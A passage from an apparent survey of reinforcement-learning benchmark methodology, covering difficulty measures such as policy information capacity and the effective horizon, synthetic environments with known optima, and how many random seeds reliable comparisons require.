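Theorists have proposed measures of difficulty that don't require a table. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, explain why two of the best known are of no practical use for common suites. The eluder dimension of a class of functions is roughly the length of the longest sequence of examples in which the earlier ones never determine the next. It can be exponentially large even for a shallow neural network, so by this measure every common environment would be effectively infinitely hard. The decision-estimation coefficient is the value of a game in which the learner balances regret against estimation error in the worst possible environment. It may well be finite for environments people care about, but there is no tractable way to compute it.

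### Measures from random policies

An approach that needs less computation is to generate many random policies and score them without training. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) did this for the five classic control tasks in Gym. They used three small network designs, with no hidden layer, one hidden layer of four units, and two hidden layers of four units each. For each design, they drew 10,000 sets of weights from a normal distribution and ran each network for 20 episodes. They avoided training because the scores would then also depend on the strengths and weaknesses of the learning algorithm.

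Random guessing can solve at least one popular benchmark. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, over 3 per cent of the random networks with no hidden layer reached the score that counts as solving the task. If a fraction p of networks succeeds, the first success takes 1/p guesses on average, or about 33 here, and 100 guesses succeed at least once about 95 per cent of the time. Solving CartPole is therefore very weak evidence that an algorithm learns well. In Pendulum, by contrast, the best of the 30,000 networks averaged about −635, far below the −140 needed.

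Oller and colleagues also plotted the scores from worst to best, since the curve's shape suggests what kind of learner would do well. CartPole's curve rises smoothly, so a method that improves a policy gradually should always find a slightly better one nearby. MountainCar's curve, for a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, has a long plateau of networks with the minimum score. A method that learns by small improvements gets no guidance there, so they recommend one with strong exploration.

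The choice of network affects the results more than is desirable. Most networks include bias terms, which are constants added to each unit's input. Without them, the top 0.1 per cent of networks in MountainCar scored about −149 or better, depending on the design. With them, the threshold for the top 0.1 per cent was −200, the worst possible score, even though the environment was the same. The method therefore measures the share of good policies among those that a given network design and distribution of weights tend to produce.

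Oller and colleagues deliberately avoided reducing the results to a single number. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, use the same kind of sampling to get one. Policy information capacity, or PIC, is the mutual information between a policy's parameters Θ and the return R:

I(R;Θ) = H(R) − E[ H(R | Θ) ].

Here H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is the entropy of the return when the policy is unknown, and the second is the average entropy that remains once the policy is known. Suppose four equally likely policies always earn 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. When the policy is unknown, the four returns are equally likely, so the entropy is 2 bits. Knowing the policy removes all the uncertainty, so the PIC is 2 bits. The PIC would be zero if all four policies earned random returns from the same distribution, or if all four always earned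 0.

Furuta and colleagues argue that a high PIC should make an environment easy because good policies are then easy to recognise. If each policy's returns follow a normal distribution with mean μ and entropy H, and a learner compares two random policies by averaging N episodes of each, the probability of ranking them wrongly is at most

E[ exp( −πeN · ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / (e^H₁ + e^H₂) )² ) ].

In this formula, π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. The bound shrinks as the means move apart and as each policy becomes more predictable, and both changes also raise the PIC.

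The PIC does not depend on how close the returns are to optimal. The four policies above would have a PIC of 2 bits even if an optimal policy earned 1,000. Furuta and colleagues define a variant, policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), which replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable for whether the episode was optimal. An episode with return r counts as optimal with probability exp((r − r_max)/η), where r_max is the highest possible return. The temperature η controls how quickly this probability falls as the return drops, and they choose the value that maximizes the POIC. In a toy environment, the POIC fell from 0.087 to 0.062 to 0.049 as the distance to the reward increased from one step to two to three. Across 12 control tasks from Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, the POIC correlated at 0.81 with the average score of a mix of learning algorithms. This is encouraging, but 12 tasks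 are few, and the sampling took 56 million episodes per task.

Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tested both measures on tasks whose order of difficulty is hardly in doubt. A simulated arm had to reach a target. It had one joint and a length of 1 metre, one joint and a length of 1.65 metres, or two joints and a total length of 1.65 metres. The reward was either dense, rising as the arm approached the target, or sparse, changing only on arrival. The researchers also trained agents on these tasks with a standard method for continuous control. Agents took longest to learn to control the two-jointed arm with dense rewards, and the unmodified method failed completely on that arm with sparse rewards.

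With sparse rewards, both measures put the three arms in the right order. With dense rewards, the PIC was 4.01 for the short arm, 4.15 for the long one and 4.20 for the arm with two joints, which is the reverse of the correct order. The POIC also incorrectly ranked the two-jointed arm as easier to control with sparse rewards than with dense ones. Nkhumise and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that the random policies come from a fixed region of possible policies, and good ones may lie mostly outside it. The second is that sampling policies at random involves no learning, while a real learner moves towards better regions as it trains.

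The way PIC is estimated may also have inflated the dense-reward figures. Nkhumise and colleagues sorted returns into 100,000 bins, as Furuta and colleagues had, and ran 500 episodes per policy. Suppose policies had no influence on returns, and the returns were spread evenly across the bins. Each policy's 500 episodes would fall almost entirely into separate bins, giving an entropy of about ln 500, or 6.2. The 5 million episodes from all the policies together would give about ln 100,000, or 11.5. The estimated PIC would be the difference, 5.3, though the true value is zero. Sparse returns can take only 51 values in this experiment, so their PIC is distorted much less.

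### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, also use random play, but as part of a simple learning algorithm for which they can calculate the number of steps needed. They consider deterministic environments with a fixed starting state, A actions and episodes of T steps. Solving such an environment means finding one good sequence of T actions, an open-loop policy that doesn't need the observations. If only one of the A^T possible sequences earns a reward, no algorithm can do much better than trying them one after another, which takes about T·A^T/2 steps for an even chance of success. With 3 actions and 50-step episodes, this is over 10²⁵ steps.

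Common learning methods solve some environments of that size in about a million steps, so those environments must be far from the worst case. Laidlaw and colleagues start their explanation with the Q-values of a policy that acts uniformly at random. In about two-thirds of the 155 benchmark environments they examined, always taking the action with the highest of these Q-values is optimal. Random play performs very poorly, but it tends to do a little better after a good move than after a bad one.

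Their algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy or GORP, exploits this. It has two settings, a search depth k and a number of playouts m, and it fixes one action at a time, starting from the first step of the episode:

1. List all A^k possible sequences of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes. In each one, take the actions already fixed for earlier steps, then the sequence, then random actions until the end.
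3. Average the reward collected from the current step onwards over the m episodes.
4. Find the sequence with the highest average, fix its first action as the action for the current step, and move on to the next step.

The cost follows by counting. There are T rounds, each with A^k sequences, m episodes per sequence and T steps per episode, or T²·A^k·m steps in all. Since m equals A raised to the power log_A(m), this is T²·A^(k + log_A(m)). Let m_k be the smallest m for which GORP with depth k finds an optimal policy at least half the time. The effective horizon is

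H = min over k of [ k + log_A(m_k) ],

and the sample complexity of GORP, with the best choice of k and m, is T²·A^H. The effective horizon takes the place that the full horizon T has in the worst case. It can never exceed T, because with k = T the algorithm tries every complete sequence and one episode of each is enough.

The two parts of H capture different reasons an environment may be hard. The depth k has to be large when random play makes a wrong action look best. Suppose there are three actions and three steps. One sequence of actions earns 1 at the end, and a different first action earns 0.75 at once and nothing afterwards. After the correct first action, random play finds the final reward one time in nine, so that action looks worth 0.11 and the agent takes the 0.75. If the agent plans two steps before playing randomly, the correct action looks worth 0.33, still less than 0.75. The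 agent has to plan all three steps before the correct action looks worth 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues make this precise by calling an environment k-QVI-solvable. Let Q¹ be the Q-function of the random policy. One step of Q-value iteration, the "QVI" in the name, turns Qⁱ into Qⁱ⁺¹ by replacing the next random action with the best one:

Qⁱ⁺¹(s,a) = R(s,a) + max over a′ of Qⁱ(s′,a′),

where s′ is the state that follows. An environment is k-QVI-solvable if every policy that always takes an action with the highest Q^k is optimal. The example above is 3-QVI-solvable but not 1- or 2-QVI-solvable.

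The number of playouts m has to be large when random play points the right way but only faintly. Let Δ be the difference in Q^k between the best action and the next best. (This is not the suboptimality gap above, which assumes optimal play afterwards.) If rewards are never negative, the return of a playout lies between 0 and V*, and its average is at most the best action's Q^k, so its variance is at most Q^k·V*. To detect a difference of Δ between two averages, one needs on the order of Q^k·V*/Δ² playouts. A more careful argument, which also limits the chance of an error in any of the T rounds, gives

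H_k ≤ k + max log_A( Q^k·V*/Δ² ) + log_A( 6 ln(2T·A^k) ),

where H_k is the value of k + log_A(m_k) for a particular depth k and the maximum covers the states that an optimal policy visits.

### A worked example

Take an environment with A = 3 actions and T = 10 steps, in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and ignore constants and logarithmic factors. First suppose that rewards are dense. Each correct action earns 1, and after a mistake there is nothing more to earn. At the first step, the correct action has a Q-value of about 1.5 under random play, and the others have 0. V* is 10. Q·V*/Δ² is therefore on the order of 10, and

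H ≈ 1 + log₃(10) ≈ 3.1, so T²·A^H ≈ 100 × 3 × 10 = 3,000 steps.

Now suppose that only one complete sequence earns a reward, a single 1 at the end. After the correct first action, random play has to guess the other nine, so the Q-value and the gap are both 1/3⁹ and V* is 1. Q·V*/Δ² is 3⁹, and

H ≈ 1 + log₃(3⁹) = 10, so T²·A^H ≈ 100 × 59,049 ≈ 5.9 million steps.

The two environments have the same states, actions and transitions. Any measure that leaves out the rewards, such as the diameter, gives them the same difficulty, but GORP needs about 2,000 times as much experience in the second. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. They neglect the factor 6 ln(2T·A^k), which is about 25 when k = 1, so the guaranteed number for dense rewards would be nearer 74,000.

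A third version delays all the dense rewards until the end of the episode. GORP compares total rewards, so the delay changes neither its choices nor H. Some earlier bounds use a planning window W, the number of steps an agent must look ahead if it ignores all later rewards. W is 1 for the dense rewards and 10 for the delayed ones. The table compares these bounds with exhaustive search and with a bound, based on the number of states S, for algorithms that seek out unfamiliar states.

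| Number of steps | Dense rewards | Dense but delayed | One rewarded sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, T·A^T/2 | 295,000 | 295,000 | 295,000 |
| Seeking unfamiliar states, S·A·T | 886,000 | 886,000 | 886,000 |
| Planning window, T²·A^W | 300 | 5.9 million | 5.9 million |
| Effective horizon, T²·A^H | 3,000 | 3,000 | 5.9 million |

When only one sequence of actions is rewarded, GORP needs about 20 times as many steps as exhaustive search. The effective horizon measures how hard an environment is for a learner that explores at random, so the same environment may be easier for a more sophisticated algorithm.

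### From GORP to real games

For the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, Laidlaw and colleagues calculated that H is at most 10.2. With three actions, the bound T²·A^H is about 184 million steps, compared with more than 10²⁵ in the worst case. DQN and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps) both solved it in under 1.5 million. The bound is over a hundred times higher than the number of steps they needed, but it is much closer to that number than the worst case is.

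GORP does not closely resemble PPO or DQN, so its sample complexity may differ from theirs. Laidlaw and colleagues partly answer this objection with two intermediate algorithms. One chooses actions using an estimated policy gradient, the basis of PPO, and the other fits Q-values by regression, as DQN does. Both have sample-complexity bounds similar to GORP's. The proofs don't extend to PPO and DQN, which keep changing how they explore as they learn, so whether the effective horizon applies to them has to be tested by experiment.

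In some environments, k = 1 can be shown to be enough without any calculation. Suppose the only reward is a 1 for reaching a goal before time runs out, as in the MiniGrid worlds that Laidlaw and colleagues used. An action has a Q-value above zero under random play exactly when the goal is still reachable after it, and any such action is optimal. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) contains a similar result for language models that solve mathematics problems, where each token is an action and the only reward is for a correct final answer. Such problems can still be hard if random play almost never reaches the goal. The difficulty then comes entirely from the number of playouts needed, as in the example with one rewarded sequence.

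The main practical obstacle is calculating H, which requires a complete table of the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues had to enumerate over 100 million states for some games, and they shortened episodes to between 10 and 200 steps. Their definition also doesn't cover continuous actions, which excludes most simulated robots.

### Environments with randomness

GORP fails when the environment is random. A fixed sequence of actions no longer works well if the same action can have different results. The algorithm also may never see the same state twice, which would prevent it from averaging several playouts from that state. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), an algorithm that solves both problems.

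SQIRL also works through the episode one step at a time. At step i, it plays m episodes, following the policies it has already learned for earlier steps and acting randomly from then on. For each episode, it records the state and action at step i + k − 1 and the total reward from there to the end. It then fits a function, such as a neural network, that predicts this total from the state and action. A good regression estimates the average total for a given state and action, which is by definition the random policy's Q-value. Because the function can generalize across similar states, no state has to occur twice. SQIRL then performs k − 1 steps of Q-value iteration, again by regression, to work back to step i. The policy for that step takes the action with the highest estimate in each state.

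The definition of the effective horizon changes too. With total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let Δ_k be the smallest difference in Q^k between the best and next-best action at any state and time. The stochastic effective horizon is

H̄ = min over k of [ k + log_A(1/Δ_k²) ],

counting only those k for which the environment is k-QVI-solvable. This depends on the environment alone and no longer refers to an algorithm. In the example with 3 actions and 10 steps, dense rewards give a smallest gap of 0.1 when k = 1, so H̄ is at most 1 + log₃(100), or about 5.2, compared with 3.1 before. With one rewarded sequence, H̄ is 10, as before. The new definition is more pessimistic partly because a single state where two actions are nearly equal can make it large, even if the agent seldom goes there. The sum of reciprocal gaps has the same weakness.

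Laidlaw and colleagues prove that SQIRL finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of steps that grows, in the simplest cases and leaving out logarithmic factors, as

k·T³·A^H̄·d/ε.

The new quantity d describes how complex the functions used in the regression are. GORP did not need d because it estimated values at only one state at a time. When a learner must generalise between states, more complex functions make learning harder, and their complexity can depend on whether the learner receives a short list of coordinates or an image. H̄ is the same in both cases because it depends only on the underlying states, actions, transitions and rewards.

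## The case for building environments with known properties

Computing the difficulty of an existing game can require a complete table of its states. Researchers can avoid most of that work by building an environment with the properties they want to study.

The main argument for building environments with known properties is that the established suites don't separate their sources of difficulty. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that making a standard environment harder often changes several things at once. Moving from Hopper to a simulated humanoid, for example, adds joints to control, quantities to observe and ways to fall. If a method works on Hopper but fails on the humanoid, the scores don't show which change caused the failure.

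### bsuite and MDP Playground

Osband, Doron and colleagues made an early attempt to separate the difficulties with bsuite, introduced in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*. Each experiment is meant to target one issue, leave out confounding factors, push agents beyond their normal range, come in many sizes and finish within 30 minutes on an ordinary processor. bsuite groups the results under seven abilities: basic learning, coping with noise, coping with different reward scales, exploration, memory, generalisation and credit assignment (working out which earlier action led to a reward).

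In the exploration experiment, Deep Sea, the agent starts at the top left of an N by N grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right as it goes. Each move to the right reduces the reward by 0.01/N, but moving right at every step earns an extra 1. An agent acting at random gets this extra reward about once in 2^N episodes, or once in a million for N = 20. The action that moves the agent right varies from cell to cell, so an agent can't succeed by repeating one action. Osband and colleagues compared three agents, and only Bootstrapped DQN performed well as the grid grew. It trains several networks to estimate its uncertainty and uses that estimate to guide its exploration.

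The memory experiment resembles Signpost, the invented corridor with a coloured sign, but removes one of its faults. At the first step the agent sees either −1 or +1, chosen at random. It then sees only a clock until step N, when it has to pick which of two actions matches the number, so a random guess is right half the time. Its earlier actions have no effect, so every agent reaches the final choice in every episode, however it explores.

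Osband and colleagues varied the length N from 1 to 100 and trained each agent for 10,000 episodes per length. DQN, which has no memory, learned nothing beyond N = 1. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, did well up to N = 30 and no better than chance beyond that. Its training procedure traced errors back through only 30 steps, which explains the cutoff. If they had tested only one length, this agent's memory could have looked excellent (at N = 20) or absent (at N = 40).

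In *MDP Playground*, Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) object that bsuite tests each ability in a different environment, so its difficulties still can't be adjusted one by one. They instead generate one simple environment with many settings, including the delay before a reward arrives, the share of behaviour that earns reward, the randomness of transitions and rewards, the number of irrelevant features in the observation, and whether the agent sees a state's number or a picture of it.

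For example, an environment might have eight states, two of which end the episode, and give a reward for visiting certain sequences of three states. The other six states form 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 sequences without repeats. With a reward density of 0.25, 30 of them are rewarded, and with a delay of 2, each reward arrives two steps late. A researcher can change the density and the delay independently. A DQN training run of 20,000 steps took about 35 seconds on one laptop core.

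### Do the effects appear in complex environments?

Rajan and colleagues tested whether results from the toy environment carry over to established environments by adding the same difficulties to them. They delayed rewards and randomised some transitions in four Atari games. In three MuJoCo tasks, they varied the time unit (how long each action lasts) and the action range (how strong an action can be). They then checked whether ranking the settings by an agent's performance gave the same order as in the toy environment. The rank correlation was at least 0.7 in 19 of 24 comparisons and positive in four of the other five. If each comparison covered five settings, as the toy delay experiment did, unrelated rankings would reach 0.7 about 12 per cent of the time, or in about three of the 24 comparisons.

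The agreement is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but much of it was easy to predict, because more delay and noise usually make learning harder, and two curves that both slope downwards will correlate. The test also compares each agent only with itself, so it doesn't show that a method that beats another in the toy environment will beat it in Atari.

The one comparison with no correlation was DQN in Breakout with delayed rewards. Rajan and colleagues suggest that Breakout already has long delays between an action and its reward, so adding more delay matters little. In Qbert, where rewards follow actions quickly, the same change did the most harm. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

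The time-unit experiment is better evidence that toy environments are useful. In the toy task of moving an object to a target, performance peaked at an intermediate time unit. Experts had chosen the default time unit in the MuJoCo tasks, but Rajan and colleagues then tuned it and in some cases doubled performance, which few people would have predicted.

### Synthetic Monitoring Environments

Two constructions from March 2026 extend this approach to larger continuous-control problems and also provide the optimal policy. In most such problems nobody knows the optimal policy, so researchers can tell that one agent beats another but not how far either is from optimal.

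Pleiss and colleagues generate the optimal policy first and then reward the agent for matching it. The state *s* and the action *a* are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, and the next state is

s′ = ψ(s + aW + b), with ψ(x) = (1/π) · arccos(cos 2πx).

W is a fixed random matrix that spreads each part of the action over the state, and b is a fixed random offset. The function ψ is a triangle wave that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, falls back to 0 at x = 1 and then repeats, so the state always stays between 0 and 1. For example, with one state variable, one action variable, W = 1 and b = 0.2, a state of 0.3 and an action of 0.6 give x = 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.1, so the next state is ψ(1.1) = 0.2.

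The optimal policy is a randomly generated neural network with layers of the form

y = Φ(M(x − 0.5)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the rows of M are at right angles to each other and scaled by √12. This scaling spreads the optimal actions over most of the available range. One layer gives an almost linear policy, and each further layer makes it more convoluted. In the one-variable example, with one layer and M = √12, the optimal action in state 0.3 is about 0.24.

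The reward for the step is max(0, 1 − 4e), where *e* is the average absolute difference between the agent's action and the optimal one. An agent that chooses 0.34 in state 0.3 is off by 0.1 and earns 0.6 instead of 1. An error of 0.25 or more earns nothing.

Researchers can set six properties separately:

- the number of state variables
- the number of action variables
- the number of layers in the optimal policy
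- the number of steps between reward payments
- the reward below which a step pays nothing
- the reward below which the episode ends

When the environment gives rewards only every few steps, the observation includes the step count and the reward earned but not yet given. Delaying rewards therefore doesn't hide part of the state from the agent, whereas in MDP Playground it does.

Because the optimal action is known in every state, researchers can measure exactly how far the agent falls short of it at every step of training. They can also test the agent in states it could never have met during training. Pleiss and colleagues sampled 50,000 states from the training range and from each of five surrounding shells, the outermost reaching twice the original width. Across all their experiments, accuracy averaged 1.4 per cent lower in the nearest shell than in the training range and 5.1 per cent lower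 in the farthest.

Pleiss and colleagues trained three common continuous-control methods, PPO, SAC and TD3, while varying one property at a time. PPO handled infrequent rewards best. TD3 did very well in simple settings but deteriorated fastest as the number of variables grew, while SAC deteriorated least. They present these results as a check that the environments work properly, since the results match what one would expect of the three methods.

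A serious limitation of the construction is that the agent never has to give up reward now to get more later. The optimal action earns the full reward in every state, whatever state comes next. Osband and colleagues list exploration, generalisation and long-term consequences as the three challenges of reinforcement learning, and these environments test long-term consequences only through delayed rewards and early endings.

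Two of the stated guarantees are also weaker than they look. Pleiss and colleagues write that always choosing the middle of the action range would earn a return of 0, but the formula turns negative values into 0 at each step, so they can't offset the positive ones. With four action variables and evenly spread optimal actions, an agent that ignores the state would earn about 12 out of a possible 100 per episode. Pleiss and colleagues also prove that evenly spread states stay evenly spread, but only for an action that doesn't depend on the state. In the one-variable example, the policy a = 1 − s sends every state to the same next state, 0.4. An agent could therefore spend its training in a small part of the state range.

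### Stochastic converse optimality

Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, retain the trade-off between present and future and still know the optimum. They work with costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise, as is usual in control theory. The state changes according to

s′ = f(s) + g(s)a + w,

where the drift f says where the state would go without any control, g says how strongly the action acts, and w is Gaussian noise. Each step costs q(s) + ρ(a), one part for the state and one for the action. Normally one knows f and looks for the cheapest policy, which is intractable for all but the smallest systems. Ibrahim and colleagues choose the optimal cost V* first, along with q, ρ, g, the noise and the discount γ, and then look for a drift that makes V* correct.

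Such a drift exists if there is a policy whose action a* meets two conditions in every state:

1. Small changes to the action don't change the total expected cost, so the slope of ρ(a) + γE[V*(s′)] with respect to a is zero at a*.
2. The costs add up, so V*(s) = q(s) + ρ(a*) + γE[V*(s′)], where s′ is the state that follows a*.

The cost of actions also has to curve upwards everywhere, and V* has to be smooth and grow no faster than a polynomial. The first condition needs one more safeguard, because a slope of zero can also mark a maximum or a merely local minimum. The published benchmarks avoid this problem by using quadratic costs, whose total has a single lowest point.

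With one state variable and a constant g, let q = Qs², ρ = Ra² and V* = Ps² + c, and let the noise have variance σ². The conditions then give

f(s)² = (P − Q)s² / H, where H = γ / (1/P + γg²/R),

a* = −γgP·f(s) / (R + γg²P), and c = γPσ² / (1 − γ).

If Q = R = g = 1, P = 2 and γ = 0.5, then H = 0.5 and the drift is f(s) = √2·s, or about 1.41s. The optimal action is −0.71s, and the optimal cost is 2s² + 2σ². Noise raises the cost but doesn't change the best action. An agent that does nothing accumulates unlimited cost, because the cost of each step grows as fast as the discount shrinks its weight. If a learner settles on −0.5s, a researcher can calculate, without training another agent for comparison, that its cost is 7.4 per cent above the optimum.

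With more variables, the drift can include a rotation that depends on the state. This makes the system nonlinear, but the costs still add up because rotations preserve lengths. Ibrahim and colleagues use this to generate systems resembling robot arms and wheeled vehicles. They check each system numerically, simulate it under the optimal policy and discard it if the state diverges.

They then trained five standard methods on the arms. When starting positions varied, TD3 came closest to the optimum, with an average excess of about 59 times the optimal cost, compared with 332 times for PPO, though the confidence intervals overlap. When every episode started in the same position, PPO was clearly best at 65 times, while TD3's excess was about 1,530 times. An ordinary benchmark would have shown a different winner for each starting rule, but not that both winners were extremely far from optimal.

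PPO also led on the vehicles, but it received a much larger training budget there than three of its four rivals.

Even in these environments, one setting can change more than one thing. Ibrahim and colleagues expected weak control to make an arm harder and built this into an index of difficulty, but in their experiments regret grew as control became stronger. They suggest that stronger control magnifies a learner's mistakes. Another likely reason is that their construction holds V* fixed, so the drift has to grow to cancel the benefit of better control. In the one-variable example, the drift is √(1 + g²)·s, and doubling g from 1 to 2 raises it from 1.41s to 2.24s. Increasing control strength therefore also makes the system more unstable. In the arms, it increases the nonlinear rotations as well.

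### Assumptions, transfer and relevance

Critics of purpose-built environments worry about mistaken assumptions of this kind. The makers of Atari games at least had no learning algorithm in mind. Osband and colleagues planned to accept experiments from other researchers and have a committee review them every year, which would involve more people in choosing what to test. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) reports that informative challenges were rare among randomly generated grid worlds, so even with random generation, someone still has to select them or write a program that does. A better reply to the critics is that a known optimum can expose a designer's mistake, as it did with control strength.

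A learning rule discovered in toy environments can carry over to more complex ones, but how well it does so can depend on which toy environments are chosen. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes an automated search for a learning rule that used only toy environments. Agents trained with the resulting rule played Atari reasonably well and beat A2C, a standard method, in a few games, though they did worse overall. Including chains of states with delayed rewards among the toy environments significantly improved the rule's Atari results.

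The most direct test of whether conclusions about methods transfer between environments is *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020), which repeated the original Rainbow study in four classic control tasks and five miniature Atari games. The original study had taken roughly 34,200 hours of processor time on Atari. The agent with all of Rainbow's components was again the best overall. However, learning the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average, which had helped on Atari, sometimes hurt performance in the small environments when it was the only component added to DQN.

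Obando-Ceron and Castro also tested a finding from the small environments on Atari games. DQN normally trains with the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than squared error does, but squared error worked much better in all nine small environments. On 60 Atari games, squared error with Adam, the optimiser from the small experiments, clearly beat the original combination of Huber loss and the RMSProp optimiser. With RMSProp, however, the Huber loss tended to do better, so whether the finding transferred depended on the optimiser, which is not part of the environment.

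Varying one difficulty at a time can also miss effects that appear only in combination. Rajan and colleagues found that random transitions during training improved the later performance of one method, A3C, but the improvement was clear only when the rewards weren't too noisy. If they had varied only the transitions, the benefit would have seemed general. Luo and colleagues argue that increasingly complex environments have driven much of the field's progress. Simple environments may not be able to replace them, partly because of interactions like this one. MDP Playground lets researchers vary several settings together, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

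Finally, a property can be known exactly and still not matter for the problem being studied. Osband and colleagues recommend using their experiments to diagnose problems in larger projects. Suppose a team changes how its agent explores and the agent's score on a difficult task doesn't change. If the agent now does better in Deep Sea, poor exploration probably wasn't what limited its score. If it doesn't, the change may not have improved exploration. This is a sensible use, but it depends on the difficult task requiring the kind of exploration that Deep Sea tests, which only a study of that task can establish.

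The mathematics that makes an optimum easy to know also excludes some common difficulties. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their environments have no sudden changes in dynamics and no severe bottlenecks, and Ibrahim and colleagues exclude constraints and noise with occasional extreme values. A walking robot's dynamics change suddenly whenever a foot hits the ground, so even a perfect result in the synthetic environments would be little evidence of how well a method can learn to walk.

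## The case for limiting what benchmark scores may prove

Researchers can make benchmark scores better evidence by specifying Atari exactly, computing difficulty or building synthetic environments. They can also keep the existing environments and claim less from the scores. Jordan and colleagues argue that a benchmark result should not be the only evidence for an idea, because a reliable ranking takes so much computation. In *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue that the meaning of a score depends on what the researcher wanted the simulator for.

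### How many runs a comparison needs

Training the same method twice in the same environment usually gives two different scores. The random seed, a number that sets the network's initial weights and the agent's exploratory moves, can change the result a good deal. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one method ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and about six of these would look significant at the 5 per cent level by chance alone. The experiment therefore shows that five-seed averages can differ this much, but not how often they do. Papers at the time often used fewer than five seeds, and some reported only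 their best runs.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, turned to power analysis, which calculates how many runs one needs to detect a difference of a given size. The usual formula for the number of runs per method is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. The two constants correspond to a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to language models trained by reinforcement learning, where it measured a σ of about 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per method, and a gain of 2 points takes 99.

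The formula works best when results cluster around their average, and in some environments they don't. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses language models to search for new learning algorithms, reports that runs of one such algorithm on Mountain Car either solved the task, with a return of about −130, or failed, with a return of −200. The average return was −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten. Eight of the ten runs succeeded. If the true success rate is 80%, about one in ten sets of three runs will contain at least two failures.

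Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied how much scores vary between runs on Atari 100k, a test of fast learning that allows 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. They trained several published methods 100 times per game, then drew small sets of runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. The median score across games varied so much that a reliable estimate took 50 to 100 runs, while most papers had used three or five.

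"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. If eight runs score 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 9, the ordinary mean is 1.39 and the interquartile mean is 0.35. The paper also recommends reporting a confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap. This method redraws every game's runs at random from that game's actual runs, allowing repeats, and then recomputes the overall score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of these scores forms the interval.

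Much of the apparent progress in published results disappeared when the results were reanalysed with these tools. On the DeepMind Control Suite, most methods did not consistently rank above those they were reported to beat. On Procgen, several methods reported as improvements had only a 50 to 70 per cent chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game.

Intervals from very few runs can still mislead. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning on a fast simulator, compared results from 3 and 20 seeds. In two of its eight tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 did not.

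### Why more seeds cannot make a benchmark representative

The bootstrap resamples runs but keeps the games fixed. It estimates whether repeating the experiment would give a similar result. In the invented Signpost corridor, a thousand seeds would only confirm that the new method wins there, and the method might still lose its advantage if the corridor had a bend.

Drawing games at random, as well as runs, would show how much the result depends on a few games. It would support a conclusion about other games only if the 26 games were a random sample from a defined class of problems, which they are not. Defining that class would be a task for the science of benchmarks that Voelcker and colleagues propose.

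More runs give a more precise estimate of an agent's return, but they don't show how the agent got it. Henderson and colleagues found that an agent in Gym's Swimmer can get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing.

The interquartile mean can hide a method's failures. If a method fails completely on a few games, its score drops little, because most of those runs are in the bottom quarter, which is discarded. Jordan and colleagues use the ordinary mean because anyone who wants a method that works reliably everywhere needs to count those failures.

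### What a reliable ranking costs

Checking how often confidence intervals contain the true value requires knowing that value. Jordan and colleagues approximated the true values by running eight standard algorithms on 14 small environments, including Mountain Car, CartPole and several grid worlds, about 334,000 times per algorithm-environment pair. They then sampled from these runs to simulate 1,000 studies at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per pair, and counted how often a study's intervals missed these estimates.

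Of the two main schemes for weighting the environments, one counts them all equally. The other finds the weights by solving a game in which one player picks algorithms to raise the score while an opponent picks environments and reference algorithms to lower it. This prevents an algorithm from coming first just because the weights suit it.

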